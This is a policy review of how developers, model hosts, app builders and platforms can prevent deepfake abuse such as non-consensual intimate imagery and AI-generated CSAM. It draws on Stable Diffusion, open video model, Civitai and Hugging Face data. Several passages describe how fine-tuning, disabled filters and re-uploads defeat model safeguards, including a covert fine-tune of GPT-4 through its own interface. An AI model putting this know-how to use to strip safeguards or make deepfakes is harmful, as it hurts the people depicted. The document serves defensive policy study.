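# Preventing misuse of synthetic media: dividing duties between AI developers and platforms

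## The companies involved, from training a model to showing an image

Synthetic media are images, video or audio that AI generates or alters. Deepfakes are synthetic media that realistically show a real person doing or saying something they never did. Most synthetic media are harmless. The harmful kinds that recur in research and law are non-consensual intimate imagery (NCII), meaning sexual or nude images of a person made or shared without their consent; child sexual abuse material (CSAM), including AI-generated material; fraud, such as using a cloned voice to ask a relative for money; and political deception, which attributes invented words or acts to a public figure.

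Research concentrates on NCII and CSAM, probably because they are common and researchers can count them. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a broad review of the evidence on AI risks, cites an estimate that 96% of deepfake videos are pornographic and a survey of more than 16,000 people in ten countries, of whom 2.2% said someone had generated intimate images of them. Much of this material is on public websites, and hotlines record reports of CSAM. According to *Video Deepfake Abuse* (Kamachee, Casper and colleagues, 2025), the US National Center for Missing & Exploited Children received 4,700 reports involving generative AI in 2023 and 67,000 in 2024, figures that also include related offences such as grooming guides. Fraud is harder to count because embarrassed victims and institutions often don't report it. AI companies that investigated political influence operations found little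 sign that people shared the content widely. A fake nude does harm even when every viewer knows it is fake, so labelling it is not enough and the question becomes who could have blocked it.

### Eleven technologies in five roles

Many companies stand between a trained model and a viewer. *How to Stop Playing Whack-a-Mole* (Ding, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) reviews more than a hundred sources (research papers, journalism, laws and advocates' reports) and sorts the findings into eleven technologies with five roles.

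| Role | Technologies | Who runs them |
|---|---|---|
| Creation | Training datasets; generative models; interfaces to those models | Dataset compilers, model developers, app builders |
| Distribution | Distribution channels | Content platforms such as X, and sites devoted to deepfakes |
| Proliferation and discovery | Deepfake creation communities; search engines; advertising platforms; app stores | Forums and chat groups, Google, Microsoft, Meta, Apple |
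| Infrastructural support | Developer platforms; critical service providers | Model hosts such as Hugging Face and Civitai; cloud, domain-name and sign-in services |
| Monetisation | Payment processors | Card networks, PayPal, cryptocurrency services |

These are functions, and one company can perform several of them. Google runs a search engine, an advertising network, an app store, a sign-in service and a family of generative models. The map shows where someone could act, but not how much each place matters.

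Kamachee and colleagues describe part of this process as a supply chain for open-weight video models, which anyone can download. A developer releases a model, and a host distributes it. Other people fine-tune it, which means training it further to change what it can produce, and upload their variants back to the host. App builders offer some of these variants through simple websites, while people with enough skill run a model at home. The paper treats developers and hosts as the bottlenecks because there are few of them, compared with many modifiers and users.

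### From the training data to the model

In a hypothetical case, a fifteen-year-old boy saves a classmate's photo from her Instagram page and uploads it to an app he found through a search engine, which returns a fake nude image of her. He posts it from a throwaway account, and by evening other pupils have copied it elsewhere. Because she is a minor, the image is CSAM as well as NCII.

The chain begins years earlier with whoever gathered the training images, who can inspect what they collect. *Guidance for Safe Foundation Model Deployment* (2023), from Partnership on AI, a non-profit coalition of companies and civil-society groups, recommends hash matching, which recognises copies of known abuse images by comparing short digital fingerprints. It also recommends keeping pictures of children apart from adult sexual content. The compilers know nothing about this particular girl. They can only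 reduce the harmful material that later models learn from, and only if they act before training starts. LAION-5B, the public collection behind the early Stable Diffusion image models, appeared in March 2022. A researcher reported CSAM in it in December 2023, and a cleaned version followed in August 2024, when the models had long been in circulation.

The model developer decides what the model learns and how other people can use it. A trained model is a file of numbers called weights. If the model is closed, the file stays on the developer's servers, and users must send their requests there. The developer can check each request, check the image before returning it, log both, close a user's account, and quickly tighten the checks for all users.

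The developer of an open-weight model releases the model file itself. The boy, or the builder of the app he uses, runs it on another machine, where the developer can't see how it is used. Whoever controls that machine can switch off any safety filter that came with the file. Safeguards inside the weights last longer, but fine-tuning can undo those too. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that nobody can withdraw all existing copies, and that a developer cannot make users install a corrected version.

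When OpenAI released DALL-E 2 in April 2022, it kept the model on its own servers, filtered the training data, screened requests and results, and suspended suspicious accounts. In August Stability AI released Stable Diffusion 1.0 with open weights, a licence that nobody could enforce in practice and a filter that users could easily disable. Kamachee and colleagues know of no evidence that anyone used DALL-E 2 at scale to make NCII of particular people, while derivatives of Stable Diffusion became effective tools for it. This comparison probably overstates the closed model's safety a little, because anyone whom DALL-E 2 refused after August had a free alternative and so little reason to spend time beating OpenAI's filters.

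A company that keeps its model's weights private can control how the model is used but may fail to, as xAI did with its chatbot Grok in late 2025. Some companies also sell fine-tuning of their closed models as a service, which makes the distinction between closed and open models less clear. *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* (Williams, Schuett and Anderljung, 2025) cites an experiment in which researchers covertly fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4 through the company's own interface until it acted on harmful instructions.

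### From the model host to the viewer

If the app runs on an open model, its builder very likely got the file from a model host. The host can read a model's name, tags and description, and can delete the page. This lets it identify a variant advertised for undressing people, but not a general-purpose model that happens to be good at it. Like the developer, the host can't see how a model is used after it is downloaded. If the host also runs models on its own servers for visitors, however, it may have much the same monitoring powers as an app builder, as Partnership on AI's *Risk Mitigation Strategies for the Open Foundation Model Value Chain* points out. The coalition also suggests that hosts review some models before upload, but concedes that this suits iterative development badly and might turn a neutral host into a publisher.

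No company sees more than the app builder, which receives the girl's photo, the instruction and the finished picture, and can refuse at each point. This is a real safeguard in a general-purpose app, but not in a nudify app, which exists to make clothed people appear nude and so sells what a safeguard would block. Other builders may want to prevent misuse but be unable to. Brown (2023), in *Allocating accountability in AI supply chains*, warns that small firms selling directly to customers may lack the access to fix a fault further up the supply chain. Developers, in turn, may not know how apps use their models. Ding and colleagues know of no study that connects nudify apps to their underlying models, so a developer may never learn that its model was used to make someone appear nude.

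The app also depends on service suppliers: an app store, an advertising network, a payment processor, a cloud host and a sign-in service. These companies see a listing, an advert, a stream of payments or a customer account, but not usually the girl's photo. They therefore cannot single out one picture, but they can cut off the whole app once they recognise what it is. The search engine similarly handles the boy's query and the page it ranks, and can rank that page lower or remove it from the results. In one audit that Ding and colleagues cite, searches for such tools on Google, Yahoo and Bing all turned up at least one in the first 20 results.

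A content platform first receives the picture when the boy posts it. The platform can see his account and, later, any complaint, but not the picture's history. A nude image does not show whether the person in it is an adult who agreed to it, and a face is poor evidence of age. A watermark, a signal in the media that software can detect, could reveal that AI made the picture, provided the app added one and nobody removed it. Once someone has identified the picture, the platform can delete it and use hash matching to catch copies. Another site cannot recognize those copies this way unless the two share fingerprints, and a second fake made from the same Instagram photo has a different fingerprint. If the pupils share the picture in an encrypted chat, the company carrying it cannot see it.

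### Three laws that recur

The EU's AI Act puts duties on providers, who place an AI system or model on the market, and on deployers, who use a system professionally. Providers of general-purpose models must document them, and also evaluate and secure the ones that pose systemic risk.

The hosting exemption in the EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) protects a service that stores users' posts from liability for illegal ones if it does not know about them, or removes them promptly once it does. The Act also requires the largest platforms and search engines to assess and reduce the wider risks their services create.

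Section 230 of the US Communications Decency Act generally bars courts from treating an online service as the publisher of what its users post, even if the service ignores complaints. The protection covers only content that someone else provided, so it may not cover a picture that the company's own model generated.

### Multiplying the stop rates

Suppose each stage stops a certain share of the attempts that reach it, its stop rate *s*. If the stages work independently of one another, then

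share of attempts reaching a viewer = (1 − *s*₁) × (1 − *s*₂) × … × (1 − *s*ₙ)

Suppose, hypothetically, that the developer's safeguards stop 50% of attempts, the app's filter stops 20% of the rest, and the content platform stops 40% of what remains. Of 100 attempts, 24 produce a picture that reaches a viewer (0.5 × 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.24). Together the stages stop 76, though none stops more than half of what reaches it. Halving the share that any one stage lets through halves the total, wherever that stage is in the sequence. Raising the platform's rate from 40% to 70% cuts the total to 12, and so does raising the developer's from 50% to 75%. If a company stops nothing, its factor is 1, and any reduction has to come from the others.

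In practice, the stages affect one another, sometimes helpfully. *Protecting Society from AI Misuse* (Anderljung and Hazell, 2023) describes a "Misuse Chain" that runs from acquiring a capability, through the misuse and its harm, to society's response. It argues that early measures can strengthen later ones. For example, a developer's watermark stops no misuse by itself, but it can increase the share of misuse that the platform stops.

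### Displacement

Displacement, the movement of users to another tool or site after a company blocks one, has the opposite effect. The formula counts every blocked attempt as stopped for good. Suppose instead that 40 of the 50 people the developer stopped switch to a nudify app with no filters. Only the platform can now block their pictures, and 40 × 0.6 = 24 get through. Added to the original 24, that makes 48, the same as without any developer safeguards (100 × 0.8 × 0.6). Although ten people gave up, the total is no lower because the 40 who switched also avoided the first app's filter. If all 50 had switched, the total would have been 54, which is worse than if the developer had done nothing.

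Deepfake users and models have often moved to another site after a ban. When Reddit banned its deepfakes forum in February 2018, many of the forum's roughly 90,000 subscribers moved to the site MrDeepfakes. After Civitai banned models of real people in spring 2025, users re-uploaded more than 5,000 of them to Hugging Face.

MrDeepfakes closed in May 2025 when a service provider cut it off, within a week of the US House of Representatives passing the Take It Down Act, which prohibits publishing NCII. Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *Deepfake Pornography is Resilient to Regulatory and Platform Shocks*, treated the two events as a natural experiment. They counted weekly activity on the forum 4chan and two unnamed sites over 48 weeks, and used the sites' other pornographic sections to estimate what activity would have been without the two events. Posts and requests for sexual deepfakes ended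 up at or above the predicted level on all three sites, and the increases lasted.

That is good evidence that closing one hub does not deter everyone, but it does not show that nothing was gained. On one site the rise began before the vote, and the study does not subtract the activity that disappeared with MrDeepfakes. The law's removal duty for platforms was not yet in force, and the researchers found no sign that the three sites were taking anything down, so they measured the effect of a threat rather than of actual removals.

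Elsewhere, displacement has been partial. *Do Platform Migrations Compromise Content Moderation?* (2020) studied two communities, r/The_Donald and r/Incels, that moved from Reddit to their own websites. The numbers of active users, newcomers and posts all fell substantially, though the members of r/The_Donald who moved grew more hostile. Some of the difference may be because these communities had to rebuild on standalone sites, while people looking for sexual deepfakes could go to large existing ones.

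The effect of safeguards also depends on who is moving to other tools. Kamachee and colleagues reject what they call the "cat-out-of-the-bag" argument, that safeguards are pointless once one unguarded model exists. They do so partly because many offenders are minors with little skill. They cite evidence from piracy, where removing links from search results raised legal sales by 11 to 14%. The parallel is loose, since someone who fails to pirate a film can buy it, while a minor blocked by a safeguard has no lawful substitute. Still, a minor acting on impulse may give up after one refusal, where a forum regular would keep trying other tools.

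### Four questions for every company

1. Can it see the misuse?
2. Can it stop it?
3. What lawful use would it block as well?
4. How easily do users go elsewhere?

To account for lawful use, Anderljung and Hazell propose the Misuse-Use Tradeoff, which multiplies two ratios. The first compares the total harm of misuse with the total value of lawful use, and the second compares how much a measure restricts misuse with how much it restricts lawful use. The second ratio is easy to overestimate when misuse is rare. Suppose an image generator receives 100,000 requests, of which 100 are abusive, and its filter catches 90% of those while wrongly refusing 1% of the rest. It blocks 90 abusive requests and 999 innocent ones. That may well be worth it, since an innocent user loses a minute and the girl in an abused photo could lose far more, but the company has to deal with annoyed customers.

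An app that does nothing except undress people in images has hardly any lawful use, so little is lost by shutting it down. Developers and hosts of general-purpose models face a harder decision because, as Kamachee and colleagues observe, the capability that produces a nude of a consenting adult is identical or very similar to the one that produces a nude of the classmate.

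## Stable Diffusion and open video models: what a developer can block before release

Between August 2022 and July 2023, Stability AI released three generations of the image model Stable Diffusion, all with open weights. It barely filtered the training data for the first, removed adult content from the data for the second, and did not disclose what it did for the third. People used the three very differently, so comparing them is the closest thing there is to an experiment on what a developer can block before release.

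### LAION-5B and the first generation

The 1.x models were trained on LAION-5B, a public list of 5.8 billion links to captioned web images. LAION, the non-profit research group that compiled it, had used filters to remove CSAM, but they missed some, as Thiel (2023) reported in *Identifying and Eliminating CSAM in Generative ML Training Data and Models*. The researchers relied mainly on hash matching against databases of known CSAM and never viewed the images, according to Stanford Internet Observatory's *Investigation Finds AI Image Generation Models Trained on Child Abuse*. 404 Media's *Massive AI Dataset Back Online After Being ‘Cleaned’* (2024) reports that they found more than 3,000 suspected instances, about a third of which investigators validated.

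LAION withdrew the collection at once. Before republishing it eight months later, LAION (2024) compared it with 16.2 million fingerprints from the Internet Watch Foundation and the Canadian Centre for Child Protection, two hotlines for reporting CSAM, and with others from Stanford. It removed 2,236 links, though many were probably dead by then. It concluded that automatic filters alone are not reliable enough, and advised anyone compiling web data to get lists of fingerprints from expert organisations.

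The lists contain only images that somebody has already found. They also don't help much with adults. *The Malicious Technical Ecosystem* (Ding and Suresh, 2025) points out that a comparable database for adults is harder to build because any sexual picture of a minor is illegal, while a picture of an adult does not show whether she consented.

Deleting every known abuse image from the training data does not stop a model from making new ones. Image models can combine things they learned separately, so a model trained on adult pornography and ordinary pictures of children may be able to combine the two. Emad Mostaque, Stability AI's founder, gave this reason for filtering the training data for Stable Diffusion 2: "You can't have children and NSFW content in an open model."

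### The second generation, the backlash and SDXL

Stable Diffusion 2.0 came out in November 2022. Stability AI's *Stable Diffusion 2.0 Release* announced that the company had used LAION's classifier to remove adult content from the training images. Some users called this censorship, and The Decoder's *Stable Diffusion v2 removes NSFW images and causes protests* describes a group that planned to raise money for an unrestricted alternative. Mostaque replied that anyone who wanted adult content could add it back by fine-tuning the model.

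Stability AI loosened the filter within weeks. In *Stable Diffusion v2.1 and DreamStudio Updates 7-Dec 22* (2022), it conceded that the filter had "dramatically cut down on the number of people in the dataset", which made it hard for users to generate good pictures of people, even clothed ones. The filter for version 2.1 still removed adult content but made fewer mistakes. SDXL followed in July 2023.

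Kamachee and colleagues later counted what people had made with each generation on Civitai, the most popular site for sharing models fine-tuned for adult content. The last row of the table follows from the two above it.

| | 1.x | 2.x | SDXL |
|---|---|---|---|
| First release | August 2022 | November 2022 | July 2023 |
| Adult content in training data | Largely unfiltered | Filtered | Undisclosed |
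| Search hits for adult images | At least 179,345 | 128 | At least 300,000 |
| Models tagged as adult | 37,075 | 186 | 19,015 |
| Adult models per ordinary model | 0.49 | 0.20 | 0.69 |
| Ordinary models (implied) | About 76,000 | About 930 | About 28,000 |

Each total combines the hits from three searches, so one image may be counted more than once. Civitai also stops counting at 100,000 results per search, so two of the totals are minimums. These flaws are too small to matter when comparing 128 hits with hundreds of thousands.

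### What else changed between the versions

From Stable Diffusion 1.x to 2.x, the number of adult models fell about 200-fold, while the number of ordinary models fell about 80-fold. Only a factor of about 2.5 is therefore specific to adult content. The rest of the drop occurred because hardly anyone built anything on 2.x.

Filtering may well explain part of that general unpopularity. It removed pictures of people and drove away users who wanted adult content, who may have been some of the busiest model builders. Kamachee and colleagues quote a Reddit user who wrote that 2.0 was "abandoned because it can not generate any NSFW content". The text encoder, which turns a user's words into numbers that steer the picture, may also have contributed. Version 1.x used one from OpenAI, and 2.x used a new one from LAION. Fortune (2022) reported that celebrities and adult content had become harder to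 produce. Mostaque blamed the encoder for the missing celebrities and artists' styles, saying that OpenAI's training data had been full of them and LAION's was not. If he was right, something other than the adult filter made 2.x worse at producing the likenesses needed for celebrity deepfakes. Version 2.x also produced larger pictures, and in SDXL the network that forms the image grew from about 860 million parameters to 2.6 billion.

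Tests of the models' own output show a much smaller effect. *Mitigating Inappropriateness in Image Generation* (Brack, Friedrich and colleagues, 2023) tested eleven models on real users' prompts that were unusually likely to produce inappropriate images. For the sexual prompts, classifiers flagged 29% of the images from versions 1.4 and 1.5, 23% from 2.0 and 22% from 2.1, even though 2.1 had a more lenient filter than 2.0. *Image-Perfect Imperfections* (Wu, Shen and colleagues, 2024) used 40,020 images generated from prompts likely to give unsafe results, most of them sexual. The unsafe share was 20.9% for version 1.5, 14.4% for 2.1 and 11.3% for SDXL.

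These studies measured how often an unmodified model produces explicit content, but not how convincing that content is, whether it resembles a particular person, or how easily the model can be fine-tuned, which are probably what mattered to the people uploading to Civitai. Of the three models, SDXL was the least explicit as released but had the highest proportion of adult variants, so a test of the released model is a poor guide to what variants others will make from it. Schneider and Hagendorff's *When Image Generation Goes Wrong* (2024) is consistent with this, since models downloaded from Civitai produced more harmful images than those from Hugging Face.

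SDXL is also awkward evidence because Stability AI published no details about whether it filtered adult content from the training data. Kamachee and colleagues think the company went back to training on adult content after the backlash, while Wu and colleagues suppose that it filtered again, but both are guessing. If Wu and colleagues are right, SDXL became a favourite for adult content despite the filtering.

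Filtering probably made 2.x less useful for adult images, but these figures can't show by how much. Kamachee and colleagues claim only an association. The counts also show only which model people chose, not how much adult material they made in total, and someone who gave up on 2.0 could immediately return to 1.5.

### How long each safeguard lasts

Creţu, Kireev and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Concept Filtering Defenses against Child Sexual Abuse Material Generation*, propose a standard for judging safeguards. A model is secure against a given attacker if

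time to alter the model + (time per image × number of attempts needed) ≥ *t*

where *t* is a period long enough to defeat that attacker. They give 20 years as an example. Users of a closed model usually can't alter it, so its developer has to drive up the number of attempts. Anyone can alter an open-weight model, and its developer should aim to make this take about as much effort as training a new model from scratch.

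A developer cannot rely on an output filter, a separate program that checks each finished image, to block misuse of an open release, because people can run the model without it. Users can also switch off a technique that Brack and colleagues tested, which steers each image away from a written description of unwanted content during generation. With Stable Diffusion 1.5, it cut the share of sexual images from 29% to 5%, a much larger reduction than filtering the training data achieved. The researchers argue that a model trained on such material is better at avoiding it, so leaving it in the training data has value. This is a serious argument against heavy filtering for a company that runs the model on its own servers and can keep the steering on.

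A licence that forbids non-consensual intimate imagery doesn't make it harder to produce, though it may give the developer a legal claim against a business that breaks the licence, if the developer finds out. In a staged release, the developer first offers the model through its own servers, watches how people misuse it, and fixes what it can before publishing the weights. This monitoring ends when the weights are published, but the developer can use what it has learned by then to change the weights themselves.

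Filtering the training data still has an effect after release, because someone has to retrain the model to add what was left out. How much work that takes is uncertain, though Mostaque thought it much easier to add content to a model than to remove it. Only one person has to do the retraining, since they can upload the variant for everyone else, so the safeguard depends partly on whether model hosts take such variants down.

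Unlearning trains a model to suppress a concept it has already learned. It takes less computation than retraining from scratch on clean data, but it is easier to reverse. Abdalla, Shaheen and colleagues (2025) found in *GIFT* that a model treated with one well-known method soon produced explicit images again when they fine-tuned it on such images. Unlearning suits hosted services better than openly released models, because visitors to a hosted service can't freely retrain the model. According to *Evaluation without Generation* (2026), Civitai uses a form of unlearning against CSAM in its own online image generator.

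GIFT is meant to make a model resist retraining. It alternates between training the model to stay good at harmless images and training it to be bad at unwanted ones, pushing its internal responses to them towards random noise. The noise matters because a model can stop producing a concept while still storing information about it, which fine-tuning can bring back. When Abdalla and colleagues fine-tuned the protected model on explicit images, it still produced noise or failed pictures after 2,500 steps, each a small update to the weights. It could still learn harmless subjects. An earlier method had blocked explicit images just as well but damaged everything else.

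The reported results end at 2,500 steps, so this test does not show where the protection breaks. The protection weakened sooner in tests with artists' styles. After about 600 steps, the model began to copy individual training images, though it did not regain the general ability to paint in the style. The tests covered one concept at a time, on Stable Diffusion 1.5, against simulated attackers who had few images to train on, and the paper states that the method "does not guarantee full immunity". *Beyond the Binary* (2026), a policy paper on open-weight AI, calls tamper-resistant training and unlearning promising but "early-stage and technically demanding".

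A newer idea is to protect particular photographs. Some tools already let people treat their pictures so that AI models have trouble editing them. *Beyond User-Side Defenses* (2026) proposes that developers train open-weight models to refuse to edit treated pictures. It requires the protection to stop the actual misuse, still allow edits to ordinary pictures, work with existing tools and survive changes to the weights. The last requirement is the hardest to meet, for the same reasons as with GIFT. The approach would protect the classmate in the earlier example only if she had treated her photo before posting it.

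### Removing children from the training data

Mostaque's remark implied that a developer had two options, and Stability AI chose to remove the adult content. Thorn, a child-safety organisation, recommends keeping children out of any dataset that contains adult material, and companies including OpenAI, Meta and Google have pledged to follow its guidance. Creţu and colleagues knew of no earlier assessment of whether keeping children out of the dataset prevents CSAM. They concluded that current methods give limited protection for closed models and none for open-weight ones.

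Filtering images of children out of training data falls short partly because detection is imperfect. The best of more than 20 automated methods found 94% of the children in test collections, which would leave millions of pictures of children in a dataset the size of LAION-5B. Even perfect filtering would not be enough for open-weight models, because fine-tuning can restore the removed concept. Filtering also made some models worse at drawing playgrounds and more likely to draw mothers as older.

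For legal and ethical reasons, the researchers used a harmless stand-in for CSAM, and real CSAM may be harder or easier to produce. They also tested filtering alone, but the owner of a closed model would add other checks.

This result hardly conflicts with the Stable Diffusion counts. Kamachee and colleagues accept that a filtered model can always relearn what was removed, and they count the people who won't bother to retrain it. Creţu and colleagues consider offenders who already break the law, are in no hurry and may pool their resources. A delay of hours or days would not stop them. Data filtering is therefore a weak defence against committed producers of CSAM, but possibly a useful one against everybody else.

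### Video models in 2025 and 2026

Photorealistic video is now almost as easy to make as photorealistic images were in 2022. In January 2026 the Internet Watch Foundation reported that the number of photorealistic AI videos of child sexual abuse it found had risen 26,362% in a year. The percentage is so large because it had found hardly any the year before, which shows how recent the capability is.

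Kamachee and colleagues studied ten families of open-weight video models, each with more than 10,000 monthly downloads on Hugging Face in October 2025. They counted search results for each family on six Reddit forums, on Civitai and in an archive of Civitai's models. Two families, Alibaba's Wan 2.x and Stability AI's Stable Video Diffusion, accounted for 86% of the results on the adult forums and 40% on the ordinary ones. Wan alone accounted for 62% of the adult model results on Civitai and the archive, and 41% of the ordinary ones. Among finished videos on Civitai, it accounted for 94% of the adult ones but also 91% of the rest, so nearly everyone there was using it.

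The researchers then read the developers' technical reports on the same ten families, looking for five safeguards.

| Safeguard | Families whose developers mention it |
|---|---|
| Filtering adult content from training data | 2 (one of them only by email) |
| Unlearning or resistance to fine-tuning | 0 |
| Testing for adult content | 2 (one of them only by email) |
| Staged release | 0 |
| Licence terms against NCII | 5 |

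None mentions testing the model under fine-tuning, in which the developer retrains its own model on unwanted material, as an attacker would, to see how quickly the safeguards fail. This is the most important test for open-weight models, because fine-tuned variants account for much of the misuse. A language-model developer already used the method in 2025, according to Kamachee and colleagues. Testing for CSAM this way is legally difficult, because producing the material is a crime in many places, even for a tester. *Evaluation without Generation* explores a way round this by looking in the weights for signs that someone has specialised a model for CSAM.

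A company may have used safeguards that its report does not mention. The researchers read only English-language reports, and when they wrote to all the developers, only the makers of CogVideoX replied, briefly. The audit also does not explain why people prefer some models for adult content. Wan is one of the two families whose developers say they filtered, though only in a single sentence without details. Mochi 1, whose report mentions none of the five safeguards, had 14% of the ordinary model results on Civitai and under 1% of the adult ones. The concentration shows that a handful of companies could have made a difference, but it is still unknown which safeguard would have done so.

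All of these counts, for both images and video, measure adult content, not NCII, because searching for NCII would have raised legal and ethical problems and much of it circulates in private. Much adult content shows no real person, and some of it is cartoons. Kamachee and colleagues saw no sign that the leading video models were used mainly for cartoons, but they did not check this for Stable Diffusion's variants. Adult content is a fair guide to whether a model can produce NCII, since the capability is much the same, but a poorer guide to how many people have been harmed.

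### Once an unsafe model exists

Versions 1.x of Stable Diffusion and the current versions of Wan will stay available whatever their developers do next, which raises the question of what a later developer gains by being careful. Nudify apps make the question harder. Ding and Suresh describe nearly 200 built on face-swapping models, the first of which date from 2017. Independent programmers wrote these models specifically for the purpose, so changes that a large developer makes to its next model will not affect the apps. Filters on written prompts do not help either, because the user supplies only a photo. However, it is unclear how many apps still depend on such models, because no study has traced them.

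Kamachee and colleagues answer this "cat-out-of-the-bag" argument with evidence from piracy. Legal sales rose 11 to 14% when pirate links disappeared from search results, and they cite an earlier study in which just ranking pirate sites lower moved people towards legal sources. Pirated copies remained available throughout, so making something harder to find can change behaviour even when a determined person can still get it.

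The analogy has limits beyond the lack of a lawful substitute for NCII. Higher legal sales show that some people switched, but not how much piracy remained. Discouraging most people also helps less with models than with piracy, because one person who retrains a model can supply thousands of others. More importantly, the piracy studies are about search engines, which can intervene every time someone looks for the material. The studies are therefore better evidence for action by search engines and model hosts than for anything a developer does once, before release.

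Many offenders have little technical skill, but they can use apps built by people who have more. The boy in the earlier example needed no skill because the app's builder supplied it. A model developer's safeguard stops him only if it defeats or discourages that builder, who has money to gain and needs to get around the safeguard only once.

A better reason for safeguards is that old models don't improve. Someone limited to the tools of 2022 can't make the videos that Wan makes. Stable Diffusion 2.0 lost the users who made adult images partly because they could go back to 1.5, which was only about a month old and nearly as good. A safeguard would be worth more on a model far ahead of its open rivals, at least until one of them caught up, so most of the responsibility falls on whichever developer is ahead.

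### What open weights are good for

None of this shows that developers should keep their weights private, and Kamachee and colleagues do not argue that they should. Open weights let outside researchers study how models work and fail, and they keep a few companies from controlling the technology. Every safety experiment in this section that involved retraining a model relied on open weights or open data. Openness also helped expose the abuse images in LAION-5B, which Thiel could search because it was public. Outsiders can't search the training data of a closed model such as DALL-E 2.

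Filtering also restricts lawful users. Stability AI's first filter made ordinary portraits harder to produce, and an adult who wants erotic images of invented people, or of herself, harms nobody. Kamachee and colleagues think developers can reduce the harm substantially without giving up open release, and their audit found that developers reported few safeguards, so there is clearly room to try. Staged release and testing under fine-tuning would preserve most of the benefits of open release, but they would take time and staff, which Alibaba can spare more easily than a university laboratory.

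## Civitai and Hugging Face: moderating the sites that host models

One person can retrain an image model and share it with everyone else, so preventing misuse depends heavily on which models hosting sites accept. Two of the largest sites are Hugging Face, which held more than 1.2 million models of every kind by early 2025, and Civitai, which specialises in images and had about 3 million registered users by November 2024.

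### What a host can inspect

Besides a model's name, tags and description, the host can easily check the uploader's account, the sample images and the download count. It also has the model file, but it can't tell what the model draws without running it or analysing its weights, and methods for analysing weights are still experimental. The training photos usually stay on the uploader's computer unless the user trains the model with the host's own tools, which is common. Civitai reported that users trained 446,000 add-ons on its site in 2024, according to Kamachee and colleagues.

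Most models of real people are add-ons called LoRAs, short for low-rank adaptations. An image model stores its weights in large grids. Ordinary fine-tuning changes the grids themselves, whereas a LoRA leaves each grid *W* as it is and learns two thin ones, *B* and *A*, so that the model runs with

*W* + *BA*

If *W* is 1,000 by 1,000, it holds a million numbers, while *B* and *A* might hold 8,000 each. The file is therefore small and quick to make. In *Deepfakes on Demand*, Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt (2025) found model pages and tutorials that mention as few as 20 photos and 15 minutes of training.

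The only function of a LoRA trained on photos of one woman is to make a general model draw her. Her name is usually in the title, so the host mainly has to ask whether she agreed. A general model can draw anybody doing almost anything, so the host would have to weigh all its lawful uses against all its harmful ones.

However, the add-on supplies only her likeness, and any sexual content comes from the general model the user combines it with. Most of the add-ons covered in Transformer's *Why is Hugging Face hosting tools to make deepfake porn* had names or descriptions that tied them to pornographic image generators. Neither file's page has to show a sexual picture of a real person, so a host that checks each page separately may find nothing wrong with either.

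### Almost 35,000 models of real people

Hawkins and colleagues collected every model on Civitai that its uploader had tagged "Celebrity", which almost always meant a photorealistic likeness of a named person. By the end of 2024, these 34,439 models had been downloaded 14.9 million times. Uploads began in November 2022, jumped in August 2024, when the open-weight image model Flux came out, and reached nearly 2,400 in December.

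Of the 100 most downloaded models, 97 depicted women, one depicted a man and two depicted groups. Uploaders used the word "celebrity" loosely. More than 1,100 of the models had Instagram tags, and one of the people depicted had fewer than 10,000 followers on the platform.

About 15% of the models had the tag "sexy", but at most 123 had the tags "nude" or "nsfw". The low count for "nude" and "nsfw" probably reflects Civitai's rules more than how people used the models. The site prohibited sexual or suggestive pictures of real people but allowed models that could make them, which Hawkins and colleagues call a loophole. Uploaders therefore had a good reason to keep explicit content off a model's page.

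The researchers then compared Civitai and Hugging Face, using 15,349 variants of Stable Diffusion and Flux that people had downloaded more than a few times. They judged from each variant's name and description whether it was meant for making deepfakes.

| | Hugging Face | Civitai |
|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion variants | 3,872 | 7,119 |
| Of these, for deepfakes | 11 (0.3%) | 799 (11%) |
| Flux variants | 1,286 | 3,072 |
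| Of these, for deepfakes | 186 (14%) | 1,085 (35%) |

The comparison is rough because the researchers looked only at LoRAs on Civitai but also included other variants on Hugging Face. Still, before 2025, people who wanted a model of a real person mostly went to Civitai. Across both sites, 96% of the deepfake models depicted women.

Download counts are a poor measure of harm. One person may download dozens of models and never use them, while another may make any number of pictures with a single model. For ethical reasons the researchers generated no images, so they could not check how realistic or sexual the results were. They also missed models shared privately.

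The figures on uploaders are more useful to a moderator. Only 2,804 accounts had uploaded the 34,439 models. Half had uploaded one model each, and a single account had uploaded 975. Banning a few prolific users might slow the supply considerably. Cutting off their tips probably wouldn't, since the deepfake models had earned about $1,500 in total, or roughly four cents each.

### Paying for a model of a particular person

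From autumn 2023, Civitai also let users post a "bounty", a reward in the site's virtual currency for a model or image they wanted, and other users competed to supply it. One early request was for content depicting a private person with no significant presence online, according to 404 Media's *Giant AI Platform Introduces ‘Bounties’ for Deepfakes of Real People*.

*A Marketplace for AI-Generated Adult Content and Deepfakes* (Ghosh, DeVerna and Menczer, 2026) covers 4,847 Civitai bounties from October 2023 to January 2025. Requests for adult content rose steadily until they were the majority. The researchers confirmed 323 requests, about 7%, for deepfakes of real people. Most involved famous women, and some asked for explicit images, which Civitai's rules prohibited.

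The true number may be higher. The researchers used a language model to find candidates, which a person then checked. The model would not process explicit pictures, so it screened bounties that included them by title and description alone. Civitai had rated the sample images safe for work in 299 of the 323 confirmed cases, so a filter that looked only for explicit images would have missed over 90% of the cases.

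Deepfake requests were a small part of this market, but they are unusually easy to moderate. Customers describe what they want in writing before anyone makes it, and the host, which sells the currency, can refuse to publish the offer. Deepfake requests were also more concentrated among a few users than other requests were.

### The ban and the re-uploads

In early May 2025 Civitai indicated that pressure from payment processors would force it to change its content rules. Some users began saving models, coordinating on the chat service Discord. In late May the site banned all models of real people. 404 Media's *Civitai Ban of Real People Content Deals Major Blow* reports that the site cited the payment processors and new laws in the US and Europe. Civitai gave uploaders a short time before removing the models, which also gave the archivists time to copy them.

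Civitai deleted at least 50,000 models, by the count of Laura Wagner and Eva Cetinic of the University of Zurich, who had been studying the site. Their count agrees well with the earlier one of 34,439, since adding five months of uploads at December's rate gives about 46,000.

In mid-July, a journalist used the Zurich researchers' list to look for the deleted models and found more than 5,000 on Hugging Face, according to 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People*. The models' pages had generic titles, and a separate website showed users which file depicted whom. Hugging Face did not respond to requests for comment.

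The models were still up more than a week later. Transformer then sent Hugging Face links to the models it had examined. The company removed some but left others up, including a video model of an actress. The model's description referred to a film released when she was 15. Hugging Face did not ban the most prolific uploaders.

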